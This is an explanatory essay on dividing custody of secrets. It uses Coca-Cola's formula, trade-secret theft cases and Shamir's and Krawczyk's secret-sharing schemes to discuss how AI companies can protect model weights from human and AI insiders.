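# Dividing a secret among several people: Coca-Cola's formula, two-person rules and the protection of AI model weights from insiders

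## What does it mean to divide custody of a secret?

Mental Floss' *Does Anyone Know the Whole Formula for Coke?* retells a popular story that only two people know the formula for Coca-Cola, and that each knows just half. In the story, the company forbids them to fly on the same plane, because if a crash killed both, the whole formula would be lost.

The arrangement in the story is a form of divided custody, in which an organisation spreads control of something valuable over several people so that none of them can give it away alone. The story is largely legend, but armed forces and payment companies do use versions of the idea to protect cryptographic keys. The companies that build the most capable AI models have a similar problem. Their most valuable possession is a set of computer files, which they have to guard from outsiders and from the staff who build and run the models. Could they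 guard these files the way Coca-Cola supposedly guards its recipe?

### What an AI company has to guard

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers and a comparatively short program that combines them. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the program and repeatedly adjusts each number slightly until the outputs improve. The finished numbers are the model weights. California's law on frontier AI, as reprinted by Counsel Stack, similarly defines a weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training". The weights together contain what the model has learned, and a single weight means nothing to a human reader.

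Someone who copies a model's weights has, for most purposes, copied the product. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how AI companies could prevent such thefts, compared a thief with an honest competitor. The competitor needs the training data, the research behind the training methods and a lot of computing power; reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only enough computing power to run the finished model and a description of its architecture, the structure that the developer fixes before training, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. By contrast, someone who stole a soft-drink recipe would still have to build a bottling business, and could not use the famous name. Someone who stole the weights could also use the model without the safeguards that the owner applies to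 its customers, which is the reason Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives for protecting its weights.

Model weights are far larger than a recipe or a password. In 2024, RAND described frontier models as reaching terabytes (a terabyte is a million megabytes). Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 for anyone to download in July 2026. Its *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download as 1.56 terabytes. That is several hundred million times the size of a page of recipe, which takes up a few thousand bytes. Nobody can memorise the model, photograph it or read it out over the telephone. Transferring a copy takes about three and a half hours over a connection that carries one gigabit per second. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, it takes eighteen days, and somebody may notice.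 Anthropic cites this advantage for its limits on outbound traffic. The advantage is weaker against a person who can reach the machines, since 1.56 terabytes fits on a portable drive.

Size also changes what there is to divide. Two people can each memorize half of a recipe, but no engineer knows even half of a model's weights by heart. People at an AI company instead have access to the weights through an account, a badge, permission to run certain commands, or the cryptographic key that unlocks an encrypted copy. A key is short, so the old methods for dividing a secret apply to it directly, but a thief would also need a copy of the encrypted file. AI companies also have secrets that are more like recipes. RAND points out that a model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know it.

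A company can lock a recipe away and consult it rarely, but customers use a commercial model at all hours, so the machines that serve them have to keep the weights loaded and in use.

### Four arrangements and one safe

People use "two-person" loosely for several arrangements that protect against different things. Suppose a shop has a safe that opens with a six-digit combination and that no locksmith can force, which is roughly the situation with well-encrypted data. The secret is the combination, which can leak to someone who should not have it or be lost if nobody can supply it any more.

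In *duplicate custody*, the owner tells both the manager and the cashier all six digits. Each of them is a holder, meaning a person (or, in a computer system, a device) to whom the owner entrusts a secret, a copy of it or a part of it. Either can open the safe alone, so the shop can keep running if one of them dies, but either can also sell the combination without the other finding out. This arrangement is called 1-of-2 because one of the two holders is enough. By Snopes's account, Coca-Cola's rule was of this type, with two executives who could each make the syrup without the other.

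In *split knowledge*, which is a 2-of-2 arrangement, the manager learns the first three digits of the safe's combination and the cashier learns the last three. Neither can open the safe or sell the full combination alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *split knowledge* covers any separation of information under which "no one individual or team will know the whole data". But if the cashier dies, her half of the combination is lost. Today I Found Out's *Is the Recipe for Coca-Cola Really Only Known By Two People?* raises this objection to the story that two people each know half the recipe, saying it would be a disaster if anything happened to one of them and nobody had written the recipe down.

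Three digits of a six-digit combination are a fragment, a piece of the secret that its holder can read. They leave the manager with a thousand combinations to try instead of a million, which a patient person could do in an evening. NIST therefore uses a stricter definition for cryptographic keys, under which each piece must give its holder no knowledge of the key. The payment-card industry applies the same test to staff who handle keys by hand, and its standard, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, rules out simply cutting a key in two. Half a recipe also fails the test, because half a list of ingredients is still useful to a competitor. A piece that passes is called a share, and a later section explains the mathematics needed to make one.

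A *threshold* arrangement generalises both of these. Any k out of n holders can recover the secret and any smaller group cannot. In NIST's *Key share* entry the condition is again strict: k−1 shares must provide no knowledge of the key. Suppose the shop brings in its bookkeeper and wants any two of the three employees to be able to open the safe. It could do this crudely with overlapping digits:

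- the manager learns digits one to four
- the cashier learns digits three to six
- the bookkeeper learns the first two and the last two

Every pair then has all six digits. But each person alone lacks only two, which leaves a hundred combinations to try. With plain fragments, protecting against an employee's death means telling every employee more of the combination. Proper shares give the same protection without revealing more to each employee.

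The *two-person rule* governs an act, regardless of who knows the secret. Suppose the shop puts the safe in a back room and lets nobody in alone. The rule is the same whether both the manager and the cashier know the whole combination or only the manager does. NIST's *dual authorization* entry describes a system that requires the presence and actions of at least two authorised people, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step. A cashier who looks at her phone while the manager empties the safe doesn't meet that last condition. NIST's *two-person control* also requires the two people to keep the material under continuous surveillance. When software enforces the rule, it is usually called multi-party authorization. One employee makes a request, and the system carries it out only after others approve. Anthropic lists two-party authorization for access to model weights among its controls.

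Organisations often combine the two-person rule with divided knowledge. *Two-Person Integrity*, a training text for people who handle military cryptographic keys, says that two authorised people must always be present, and that the container must have two combination locks, with no one person having both combinations. The payment-card standard also requires both split knowledge and dual control, as separate measures.

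The table gives the number of people for each arrangement. A holder "turns" when he lets the secret out for any reason, including a bribe, a threat or a trick. The figures for shares assume that a holder cannot guess the rest.

| Arrangement | People who must turn before the secret leaks | People the owner must lose before the secret is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate custody (1-of-2) | 1 | 2 |
| Split knowledge (2-of-2) | 2 | 1 |
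| Threshold, 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold in general, k-of-n | k | n − k + 1 |
| Two-person rule, where both people know the combination | 1 to reveal the combination, 2 to open the safe | 2 (losing 1 stops all openings until the owner names a replacement) |

In every row except the last, the two numbers add up to one more than the number of holders. An owner with two holders can therefore protect the secret well against betrayal or against death, but not both, however he splits it. With a third holder, the two numbers can both be two. But a third holder is also another person whom somebody could recruit, so the counts alone don't measure how likely a leak or a loss is.

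The last row applies differently to a recipe and to model weights. The manager remembers the combination, so she can reveal it outside work, where the rule about the back room doesn't apply. An engineer can't memorize a model's weights even after working on it for years, so he can take them home only if he has made a copy. The two-person rule therefore suits weights better than recipes, provided that it covers every route by which someone could copy them.

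### What keeping the holders apart achieves

The ban on shared flights is a separate precaution that can be added to any of these arrangements. It is meant to prevent a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. With duplicate custody, the owner should fear an accident that kills both holders, since each knows the whole secret. The danger with split knowledge is that a kidnapper could capture both holders together and obtain both halves.

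In the Coca-Cola story, the rule that the two executives must travel on separate planes makes sense if each of them knows the whole recipe, because the formula would survive the loss of either one. But in the popular version, each knows only half. If there is also no written copy, one death is enough to lose the formula, so separate flights add risk because a crash of either plane would destroy it. The storytellers seem to have combined a precaution suited to one arrangement with a description of another.

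Keeping holders far apart does very little to prevent betrayal. Under duplicate custody, a holder in another city can sell the secret as easily as one in the next office, and perhaps more easily because no colleague is nearby. Under split knowledge, distance may discourage collusion, in which holders combine their access to do what none of them may do alone, but two people can still exchange three digits each by telephone in a few seconds. The two-person rule even requires the holders to come together, at least on the same request, whenever they act.

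Extra copies of a file raise the same problem as extra people. A second copy of the weights in another data centre would survive a fire in the first, but it is also a second place to steal from. This is duplicate custody in the table's terms. RAND leans towards fewer copies, and treats gathering all of them onto a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems as a precondition for many other controls.

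### Who counts as an insider

Here, an insider is anyone whose job gives them legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a broader definition that covers anyone who "has or had" authorised access or knowledge, so it also covers former staff. Its examples include product developers, contractors, vendors, custodians and repair people.

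At an AI company, the most obvious insider is an engineer with standing access, meaning permission to reach the weights at any time without asking. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes an October 2024 plan to replace standing access with temporary access that requires a stated justification and a colleague's approval. Many researchers need less access because they query the model or run experiments on it through internal tools, and RAND observes that most such work does not require freedom to read the full weights. A data-centre technician may have no account on the system but still be able to touch the machines that hold the weights. A contractor who maintains the software for approving access requests never needs to see the weights but could weaken the control that everyone else relies on.

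Companies sort insiders by how much access they have to the model weights. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), "basic" insider risk comes from people with no access to the systems that process weights, and "sophisticated" insider risk comes from people who have permanent access or can request it for a limited time. The label "sophisticated" is a little misleading, because an engineer needs only the right permissions to qualify, not any special skill. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) broadens the category of insiders. For the most capable models, it recommends that developers restrict employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO", and its monitoring plans count AI systems as insiders alongside humans. An AI agent that writes code inside the company has accounts and permissions much as an employee does.

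RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. They disagreed about a good deal but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. CISA separates intentional harm by insiders from negligence and accident, and having a second person check can help with all three. CISA also uses "collusive threat" for cases in which one or more insiders work with an outside criminal. Divided custody can stop a single insider from selling the secret, because he holds only his own part, but it fails if the outsider recruits enough holders to reach the threshold.

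RAND notes that measures against disloyal employees also work against outside attackers who masquerade as employees or take over their devices. The head counts in the table hold only if a different person controls each account, because software checks accounts rather than people. An attacker who controls two approvers' accounts can satisfy a two-person rule alone.

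## What does Coca-Cola actually do with its formula?

At least four versions of Coca-Cola's rule are in circulation, and they would protect the formula in different ways.

| Version | If one holder sells what he knows | If one holder dies |
|---|---|---|
| Two people each know half | The buyer gets half | Half the formula is gone, unless there is a written copy |
| Two people each know all of it and may not fly together | The buyer gets everything | The other carries on alone |
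| Two people each know all of it, and the survivor names a successor | The buyer gets everything | The other teaches a replacement |
| A "small group" knows it | The buyer probably gets everything | The rest carry on |

Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation, found the version in which each person knows half the formula in a 2014 video advertisement. Fox Business' *4 Myths About Coca-Cola That Are Entirely Bogus* suggests that this version began with an old company marketing campaign, but doesn't identify it. The detail about a successor comes from William Poundstone's book *Big Secrets* (1983), in which the surviving holder chooses another employee and passes the secret on. The company's website is vaguer. Africa Check quotes it as saying that "only a few people" in the world know the formula, and that the company has shared it with "a small group" since the drink's invention in 1886.

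People often combine the versions. Some writers say in one paragraph that the two employees each know a different part of the formula, and in another that each knows all of it.

### What the company told a court

The best evidence comes from a dispute about the price of syrup. Coca-Cola makes the syrup and sells it to bottlers, who add carbonated water. When the company launched diet Coke in 1982, it told the bottlers their existing contracts didn't cover the new drink. Two groups of bottlers sued and asked for the secret formulas so their experts could show that diet Coke and Coca-Cola were the same product.

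To resist, the company first had to prove that the formulas were trade secrets. Its general counsel, Robert Keller, submitted an affidavit (a sworn written statement) describing how the company protected them. The federal judge in Delaware, Murray Schwartz (1985), in *Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Shreveport, Inc. v. Coca-Cola Co*, summarised Keller's account:

- Company policy allows only two people at a time to know the formula for Merchandise 7X, the blend of flavouring oils that gives the drink its distinctive taste. Only those two may oversee its preparation.
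- The company refuses to disclose their names, and does not let them fly on the same plane at the same time.
- The written formula is in a vault at the Trust Company Bank in Atlanta, which only a resolution of the board of directors can open.
- Three or four people know the secret formula of each of the company's other colas, such as diet Coke and TAB, and the company takes the same precautions with them.

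The two people each know the whole formula for 7X rather than half of it, so this is duplicate custody. The secret also covers less than the legend suggests, because most of the drink's other ingredients are public knowledge.

The flight rule therefore guards only against loss. Keeping the names secret does more to prevent theft, because an outsider has to identify a holder before he can bribe or kidnap him. But secrecy doesn't stop a holder from approaching a buyer himself.

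Africa Check reasonably asks why the two would need separate planes if there is a copy in a vault. If both died, the board could open the vault, and somebody would have to learn to make 7X from the paper. That might take some time, but the company would still have the formula. A later section covers how organisations replace holders.

The written formula seems to have been better protected against betrayal than the memorized one. According to Snopes, a 1925 policy required anyone who wanted to view the formula to get written permission from the board, and then to read it in the presence of the president, the chairman or the corporate secretary. That is close to a two-person rule, but it could not stop the two holders from revealing what they remembered.

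### How far to believe it

Keller's affidavit is stronger evidence than a press release, because he swore to it in a case where the other side had good reason to challenge it. But he was speaking for a company that wanted its precautions to sound strict, and he described its policy, which doesn't show whether the company followed it. Schwartz did not try to establish who knew what. He remarked that some of the mystique was "the creation of marketing hype", but found that the company had valuable trade secrets and had guarded them carefully.

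Snopes is more sceptical. It attributes the policy largely to Ernest Woodruff, who controlled the company from 1916 until about 1931 and understood the publicity value of a secret. In 1925 he had the written formula moved from a New York bank, where it had been collateral for a loan, to his own bank in Atlanta. The limit of two people dates from the same year, and the company added the flight rule once air travel became normal. Snopes says the company meanwhile employed at least four men who could make the syrup from memory, but does not name them.

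Other writers also put the number a little above two. Mark Pendergrast, who had access to the company's archives for his 1993 history, wrote that "two or three men" knew the formula in 1974. Van Lindberg, an intellectual property lawyer, wrote in 2008 that the official number was two but that the evidence pointed to more. Fox Business puts the figure "well out of the single digits" but gives no source.

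Fox Business and Africa Check both argue that a company with hundreds of thousands of employees and sales in some 200 countries would not rely on two people. I don't find this very persuasive, because a company can make a product on a huge scale while telling very few people what is in it, and Coca-Cola has a system for doing so. It is most likely that the company had a real two-person policy for 7X in the 1980s, that a few more people may have known the formula in practice, and that the company no longer commits to a number.

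Coca-Cola does use the formula for publicity. In 2011 the company moved the written formula from the bank to a vault at the World of Coca-Cola, its museum in Atlanta, where about a million visitors a year can see the vault door. Choi (2013), in *Is Coke's 127-year-old recipe the same?*, reported that the security screens there showed tourists waving at themselves, and that a guard told her it was "a little bit for show".

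### Where the splitting really happens

Coca-Cola divides its recipe among its factories. The company ships ingredients to its syrup plants as "merchandises" numbered from 1 to 9. It tells plant managers how much of each to use and how to mix them, but not what they are. Some are easy to identify: number 1 is sugar or corn syrup, number 2 is caramel colouring, number 3 is caffeine and number 4 is phosphoric acid. Others, including 7X, are mixtures. A plant can therefore make syrup without anyone there knowing the formula for 7X.

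If a plant manager sold his instructions, the buyer would not know what several of the ingredients were. But the manager also handles the ingredients themselves. The drums are labeled with numbers instead of names, but he can still smell what is in them, and a chemist with a sample could learn more. The system works mainly because it reduces the number of people who could betray the whole secret from everyone who makes syrup to the few who make 7X.

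Fortune (2016) reported that KFC buys its herbs and spices from two suppliers so that neither learns the secret recipe. According to The Daily Meal (2018), Griffith Laboratories blends half of the ingredients and sends the mixture to McCormick, which adds the rest. Snopes describes an extra step, in which the halves go to a third location for mixing. If McCormick finishes the blend, its staff know half of the recipe and have the complete product on the premises, whereas with a third location neither supplier has to see the other's half.

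Now I Know's *How KFC Keeps its Biggest Secret a Secret* cites reports that KFC, too, has a handful of employees who know all the ingredients, under confidentiality agreements, and that its executives are not allowed to travel together. Since KFC apparently has both a split recipe and a travel ban, Snopes may well be right that the story of Coca-Cola executives each knowing half the formula came from people confusing the two companies.

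Dividing the work between suppliers can't protect a copy that exists elsewhere. In 2016 Joe Ledington, a nephew of KFC's founder Harland Sanders, showed the Chicago Tribune a family scrapbook containing a handwritten list of 11 herbs and spices that he claimed Sanders had created. If he was right, the recipe was in the scrapbook while two companies blended the spices separately and KFC kept its official copy in a 770-pound safe surrounded by two feet of concrete.

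A court case about muffins shows what happens when someone who knows the whole secret leaves. Bimbo Bakeries makes Thomas' English Muffins, which bring in about half a billion dollars a year and are known for their "nooks and crannies" texture. According to the New Jersey Law Journal (2010), the texture depended on three secrets, and most employees knew only one. Chris Botticella was one of seven people who knew all three. He had worked for Bimbo for nine years, ran its California operations and was responsible for five production facilities.

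In October 2009 Botticella secretly accepted a job with Hostess, a competitor. Bimbo did not find out until January, according to Faegre Drinker's *What You Can Learn from the Muffin Man* (2010). Until then he kept his access to product formulas, launch plans and pricing strategies. Bimbo sued, and a court barred him from starting the new job while the case continued. An appeals court upheld the ban in July 2010. The appeals judge wrote that some of the files accessed from Botticella's laptop in his last days at Bimbo were "highly sensitive", according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Court bars executive's new job with rival* (2010).

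Dividing the secret probably protected Bimbo from most of its staff, who could have told Hostess about one technique at most. It didn't protect Bimbo from Botticella, because he was one of seven executives who each knew the whole secret (1-of-7 duplicate custody, in the previous section's terms). Once he decided to leave, Bimbo had to rely on a judge, who could keep him out of the new job but couldn't make him forget the recipe.

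### When a court demanded the formula

Keller's affidavit persuaded Schwartz that the formulas were trade secrets. Under the rules he applied, the bottlers could still obtain them if they showed that the formulas were relevant and necessary to the case, and if the court found that this need outweighed the harm of disclosure. He thought the harm would be small under strict conditions. The bottlers sold Coca-Cola themselves, so they had their own reasons to keep the secret, and he suggested that the court could limit access to their trial lawyers and independent experts.

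In August 1985 he ordered the company to disclose the complete formulas for old Coke, new Coke, diet Coke, caffeine-free Coke and some experimental drinks. Three weeks later its lawyer wrote that the company would not comply, even under a strict protective order. The bottlers asked the court to rule in their favor.

Schwartz (1986), again in *Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Shreveport, Inc. v. Coca-Cola Co*, found that the company had wilfully disobeyed him, but he refused to decide the case on that ground because a smaller penalty could repair the damage to the bottlers. He let them treat a long list of facts as proved beyond dispute, including that 99% of the ingredients in diet Coke and old Coke were the same. He also made the company pay the legal costs that its refusal had caused.

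These "facts" are weak evidence of what is in the drink. Schwartz chose them to give the bottlers every advantage they might have gained from the real formulas, and some contradict each other. Under one, diet Coke has the same ingredients as new Coke except for the sweetener; under others, diet Coke contains 7X and new Coke doesn't.

In its own proposals to the court, the company conceded that diet Coke contains 7X. Keller had sworn that two people knew the formula for 7X and that three or four knew the one for diet Coke. Both figures can be right only if the diet Coke formula listed 7X by name, without its ingredients, as the instructions to the syrup plants do. Otherwise, everyone who knew the diet Coke formula would also have known the formula for 7X.

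The company had accepted losses to protect its secrets before. In a 1931 case against a business it accused of selling a substitute as Coca-Cola, the company would not put its own chemical analyses into evidence, and the court dismissed the suit. Keller also said that the company had given up producing Coca-Cola in India, a potential market of 550 million people, because the government there required it to disclose the formula.

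The number of employees who shared the formula made no difference in any of these disputes. A court or government makes its demand to the company, and the company's managers decide whether to comply. Coca-Cola kept its formula because its managers chose to lose money rather than hand it over, and they could have done so no matter how many employees shared it.

### What thieves have taken

According to the case records, the best-known theft from Coca-Cola was not a theft of the recipe. It is often described as one, as in the headline of BeverageDaily's *Prison looms for Coca-Cola recipe thief* (2007).

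In May 2006 PepsiCo gave Coca-Cola a letter from a man calling himself "Dirk", who claimed to hold a senior position at Coca-Cola and offered confidential information. Coca-Cola called the FBI, and an undercover agent began to negotiate with him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Finds Former Coke Employee Guilty in Conspiracy to Steal and Sell* (2007), "Dirk" was Ibrahim Dimson, and his source was Joya Williams, an executive administrative assistant at Coca-Cola's headquarters in Atlanta. Dimson sent the agent 14 pages of documents marked as classified, and later more documents and a sample of a drink in development. The agent gave him a partial payment of $30,000 in a Girl Scout cookie box. The FBI arrested Dimson, Williams and a third conspirator in July, on the day they expected to receive $1.5 million for the rest.

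The Justice Department's account does not mention the formula for Coca-Cola. Seyfarth Shaw's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Sentence of Coca-Cola Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets* (2008), a law firm's summary of the appeal, describes the trade secrets as related to marketing materials and also mentions a product sample. Williams still received eight years in prison and Dimson five, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ex-Employee of the Coca Cola Company and Co-Defendant Sentenced for Stealing Trade* (2007).

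Dimson had boasted that only "a handful of the top execs" had seen the information. Even if that was true of the executives, their assistant, Williams, had seen it too. Any count of the people who can reach a secret has to include those who file, carry and type it. Video cameras recorded Williams putting documents into bags at her desk, but Coca-Cola set them up after the investigation had begun. The company learned of the plot because a competitor reported it, and a less scrupulous competitor might have kept quiet.

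A decade later the company had a more damaging case, over the plastic lining inside its cans. The lining keeps the drink from corroding the metal, and in the 2010s the industry was looking for versions without bisphenol A, a chemical that some research had linked to health problems. Six chemical companies developed formulas and submitted them to Coca-Cola under non-disclosure agreements. Xiaorong You, a chemist who joined Coca-Cola in 2012, evaluated them. The appeals judge Danny Boggs (2023) noted in *United States v. You* that she was one of only a few employees with access to the formulas.

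Before Dr You arrived, each supplier kept its formula from the others, so the industry's knowledge was divided between competitors. According to NDTV's *The Plot to Steal the Secret Coke Can Liner Formula*, she pressed the suppliers for the exact amount of each ingredient, which they had never had to reveal, and threatened to block their products if they refused. Some suppliers then wrote non-disclosure agreements that covered her by name. They probably saw this as a restriction, since it limited the information to one person. As a result, her computer became the only place in the world where all of the formulas were together.

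In June 2017 Coca-Cola told Dr You that it was laying her off. She was planning a company in China to manufacture the coatings, and that August she tried to copy the files to an external drive. The company's security software blocked her. She photographed her screen with her phone. Then, on two of her last nights as an employee, she uploaded files to a personal Google Drive account, which the software allowed. The IT department did not know that she held unusually valuable secrets. NDTV also reports that a manager had given her an empty hard drive to return the formulas on, and later found it in her cubicle, still empty.

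A jury convicted her in 2021, and the judge sentenced her to 14 years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2023 but told the judge to recalculate the loss she had intended to cause. He did so and imposed the same sentence, according to SuperTalk 92.9's *Woman sentenced to 14 years for stealing trade secrets from Eastman*.

Neither thief needed to get past the two-person rule, because it did not cover what they took. A company has many valuable secrets besides the famous one, and staff need to work with them. Dividing the can-lining formulas between two evaluators might have limited what Dr You could take, but her job was to compare the formulas, and dividing them would have made that harder.

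### Recreating the drink

Someone who wants the formula doesn't have to steal it from the company, because other copies may exist and anyone can buy the drink. John Pemberton, who invented Coca-Cola, shared his formula with at least four people before he died in 1888. Pendergrast found a version among Pemberton's papers and published it in his book, but the company called it "not accurate". In 2011 the radio programme *This American Life* publicised a recipe from an old handwritten book. An Atlanta newspaper had printed a photograph of the page in 1979. The recipe listed the oils in 7X, including orange, lemon, cinnamon, nutmeg, coriander and neroli. The company's archivist said it "could be a precursor" of the original drink but was not the current formula.

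Nobody outside the company can check that answer. It may well be true, since Snopes reports that between Pemberton's day and the 1920s the company removed the cocaine, reduced the caffeine, added glycerin and replaced citric acid with phosphoric acid. But the company told Choi that cocaine was never an added ingredient and that the formula had never changed, apart from New Coke in 1985. The company doesn't seem to mind the publicity. Choi reports that when a man in Georgia tried to sell a supposed copy of the formula on eBay in 2013, the company offered journalists interviews with its corporate historian.

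Chemists can also work backwards from the drink. A 2014 analysis measured 58 aroma compounds in the three leading American colas, and found significant amounts of compounds that occur in the oils of cinnamon, lemon, orange, neroli, coriander and nutmeg. The recipe from the radio programme lists the same six oils. The match doesn't prove that the recipe is genuine, and the analysis covered competing brands too, but it suggests that a laboratory could work out much of the formula. Rules about who may know the formula can't prevent this, because anyone can buy the drink and analyse it. AI companies have a related problem with competitors who learn from a model's answers, which a later section discusses.

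An imitator would still have trouble making an exact copy. According to Snopes, the recipe calls for a cocaine-free extract of coca leaf, and only one American company, Stepan, has a permit to import and process the leaves. Snopes expects that Stepan would refuse to sell the extract to a competitor.

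## How can a secret be split so that one share reveals nothing?

In the example of the shop's safe, the manager knew half of the combination and could guess the rest in an evening. A longer code doesn't solve the problem. Someone who knows half of a 16-digit code has only 10⁸ values left to try instead of 10¹⁶. A computer that tests a million codes a second would need more than three centuries to try all 10¹⁶, but only 100 seconds to try the remaining 10⁸.

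Someone with one proper share still has all 10¹⁶ possible codes to try. Yet two such shares together give the code, and for two holders the method takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### Two holders and a random number

Suppose the combination of the shop's safe is 482915. The owner rolls a ten-sided die six times and gets 730264. She adds the two numbers digit by digit, dropping any carry so that 4 + 7 gives 1 instead of 11, and gets 112179. She gives the random number to the manager and the sum to the cashier. To open the safe, they subtract the manager's number from the cashier's, again digit by digit, and get 482915.

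The manager's number came from a die, so it has nothing to do with the combination. The cashier's number, 112179, does depend on the combination but reveals nothing about it. For each of the million possible combinations, exactly one random number would have produced 112179, and the owner was equally likely to roll any of those numbers. The cashier therefore can't guess the combination any better than a stranger could. Gasarch's *Lecture Notes on Secret Sharing* describes the requirement as each holder alone having "NO IDEA" of the secret. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security, which means it holds even against unlimited computing power.

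The owner needs a new random number for each secret. If she used 730264 again for a second safe, the cashier could subtract one sum from the other and learn how the two combinations differ.

The method also works for more people. The owner gives each holder except the last a random number, and gives the last holder the secret plus the sum of those numbers. But every holder must take part to recover the combination, so it is lost if one of them dies.

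### Shamir's scheme

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a way to set the threshold at any number of holders. *How to Share a Secret* starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, each group of five needs its own lock that none of the five can open, and eleven people can form 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. The other six scientists each get a key to that group's lock, so everyone carries 252 keys.

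Shamir replaced the padlocks with a calculation that meets the strict threshold condition that any k − 1 shares must leave every possible value of the secret equally likely.

For a threshold of two, the calculation uses a straight line. The owner draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each holder a different point on it. Two holders can redraw the line and see where it crosses the axis, because only one line passes through both of their points. A single holder cannot work out where the line crosses, because many lines pass through one point.

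The numbers have to go round like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 17 hours, numbered 0 to 16, the number after 16 is 0, so 18 becomes 1. Mathematicians call this arithmetic modulo 17. Suppose the secret is 11 and the owner picks the slope 7 at random. Her line is f(x) = 11 + 7x, and the shares are:

- holder 1: f(1) = 18, which becomes 1
- holder 2: f(2) = 25, which becomes 8
- holder 3: f(3) = 32, which becomes 15

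She hands out the shares and destroys her notes. To recover the secret later, holders 1 and 2 combine their shares. Their line rises from 1 to 8 in one step, so its slope is 7. One step back from holder 1's point, the line is at 1 − 7 = −6, which is 11 on the clock. Holders 1 and 3 get the same answer, because their line rises by 14 over two steps, which also gives a slope of 7. If the rise doesn't divide evenly by the number of steps, the holders look for the slope that gives the right rise on the clock when multiplied by the number of steps. There is always exactly one, because 17 is a prime number.

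Now suppose holder 1 tries to find the secret alone. He knows that the secret plus the slope makes 1 on the clock. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 1. If the secret were 1, the slope would be 0, and if it were 2, the slope would be 16. Each of the 17 possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits. The true pair, 11 and 7, is one of these 17 pairs, but the owner chose the slope at random, so holder 1 has no reason to prefer it to the others.

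A single share reveals nothing only if the owner allows a slope of 0 and does the arithmetic on the clock. A slope of 0 would make every holder's share the secret itself, but if she ruled it out, holder 1 would know that the secret is not 1, the value of his share. In ordinary arithmetic, holder 2's share would be 25. Since that is the secret plus twice a whole number, he would know that the secret is odd.

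For a threshold of three, the owner uses a parabola instead of a line, because three points fix a parabola and two do not. In general she picks a polynomial

q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

in which a₀ is the secret and the other k − 1 coefficients are random. Holder i gets q(i). The clock needs a prime number of hours, more than both the largest possible secret and the number of holders. The proof is the same as for the line: with k − 1 shares, exactly one polynomial fits each possible secret.

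Shamir recommends setting n = 2k − 1, so that, for example, any three of five shares recover the secret. The owner can then lose any two shares and still recover it, and a thief who obtains two of the remaining three learns nothing. Some people can also be given more shares than others. In one of Shamir's examples, any three executives can sign a company's cheques. A vice-president holds two shares and needs only one colleague, and the president holds three and can sign alone.

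George Blakley published a different scheme in the same year, which Shamir calls somewhat less efficient. For a threshold of three, each share is a plane in space, and the secret is the point where three planes meet.

Shamir's cheque-signing machine also has a weakness that matters for model weights. When the executives insert their cards, the machine rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir writes that nobody needs to protect the machine against inspection because it contains no secret, but this is true only while it is idle. An insider who had tampered with it could keep a copy of the key the next time three honest executives used it.

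### Sharing a file of a terabyte

A computer file is also a number, so in principle a company could apply Shamir's scheme directly to a model's weights. But each share has to be at least as long as the secret. On the 17-hour clock, holder 1 alone can't rule out any of the 17 possible secrets, but with holder 2's share the two can identify the right one. Holder 2's share therefore needs at least 17 possible values. By the same reasoning, each share of a one-terabyte file takes up about a terabyte. Five holders would store five terabytes in total, and three of them would have to send three terabytes to one place whenever the company wanted to use the model.

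In practice, organisations encrypt a large file and split only the key into shares. A typical key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, and each share is within a few bits of that length. The encrypted file can be stored on an ordinary server.

This gives up some of the mathematical guarantee. Someone with the encrypted file and unlimited computing power could try every key until the file made sense. There are 2²⁵⁶ keys, a 78-digit number, so nobody can do this in practice. Krawczyk argues in *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993) that the loss is "in no way a practical limitation". Most real systems that use perfect sharing also depend on ordinary encryption, for instance to send the shares to their holders.

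Krawczyk, then at IBM, was looking for a middle course between copying the whole file five times and leaving it on one server. His method has three steps:

1. Encrypt the file with a random key.
2. Cut the encrypted file into n pieces with some redundancy, so that any m of them are enough to rebuild it. Each piece is 1/m of the file's length.
3. Share the key among the same n holders with Shamir's scheme, also with a threshold of m, and give each holder one piece and one key share.

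The file is already encrypted, so its pieces don't have to hide anything and can be much shorter than Shamir's shares. Krawczyk's example is a confidential database on five servers, any three of which can recover it. The table applies his example to a one-terabyte file.

| Method (3 of 5 holders) | Each holder stores | Total storage | If two holders lose everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the file directly | 1 TB | 5 TB | The file survives |
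| Encrypt, share the key, keep one encrypted copy | 32 bytes | About 1 TB | The key survives, but the file still depends on one server |
| Krawczyk's method | 0.33 TB and 32 bytes | 1.67 TB | The file survives |

With Krawczyk's method, a thief who breaks into two of the five servers doesn't get the complete encrypted file. Even if somebody later leaked the key, he would still be missing a third of a terabyte.

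Other schemes shorten the shares by letting each one reveal a little about the secret. Krawczyk distrusts these because it is hard to know how useful the leaked information is, even though the amount is easy to measure. A thief with too few shares to recover the secret may still be able to rule out particular values.

Krawczyk also points out that once the holders have reconstructed a shared key, anyone who saw it can read everything encrypted under it, past and future. A company that encrypted every version of its model with one key would therefore expose all of them the first time its holders recovered any version. Using a separate key for each version avoids this but requires more key ceremonies.

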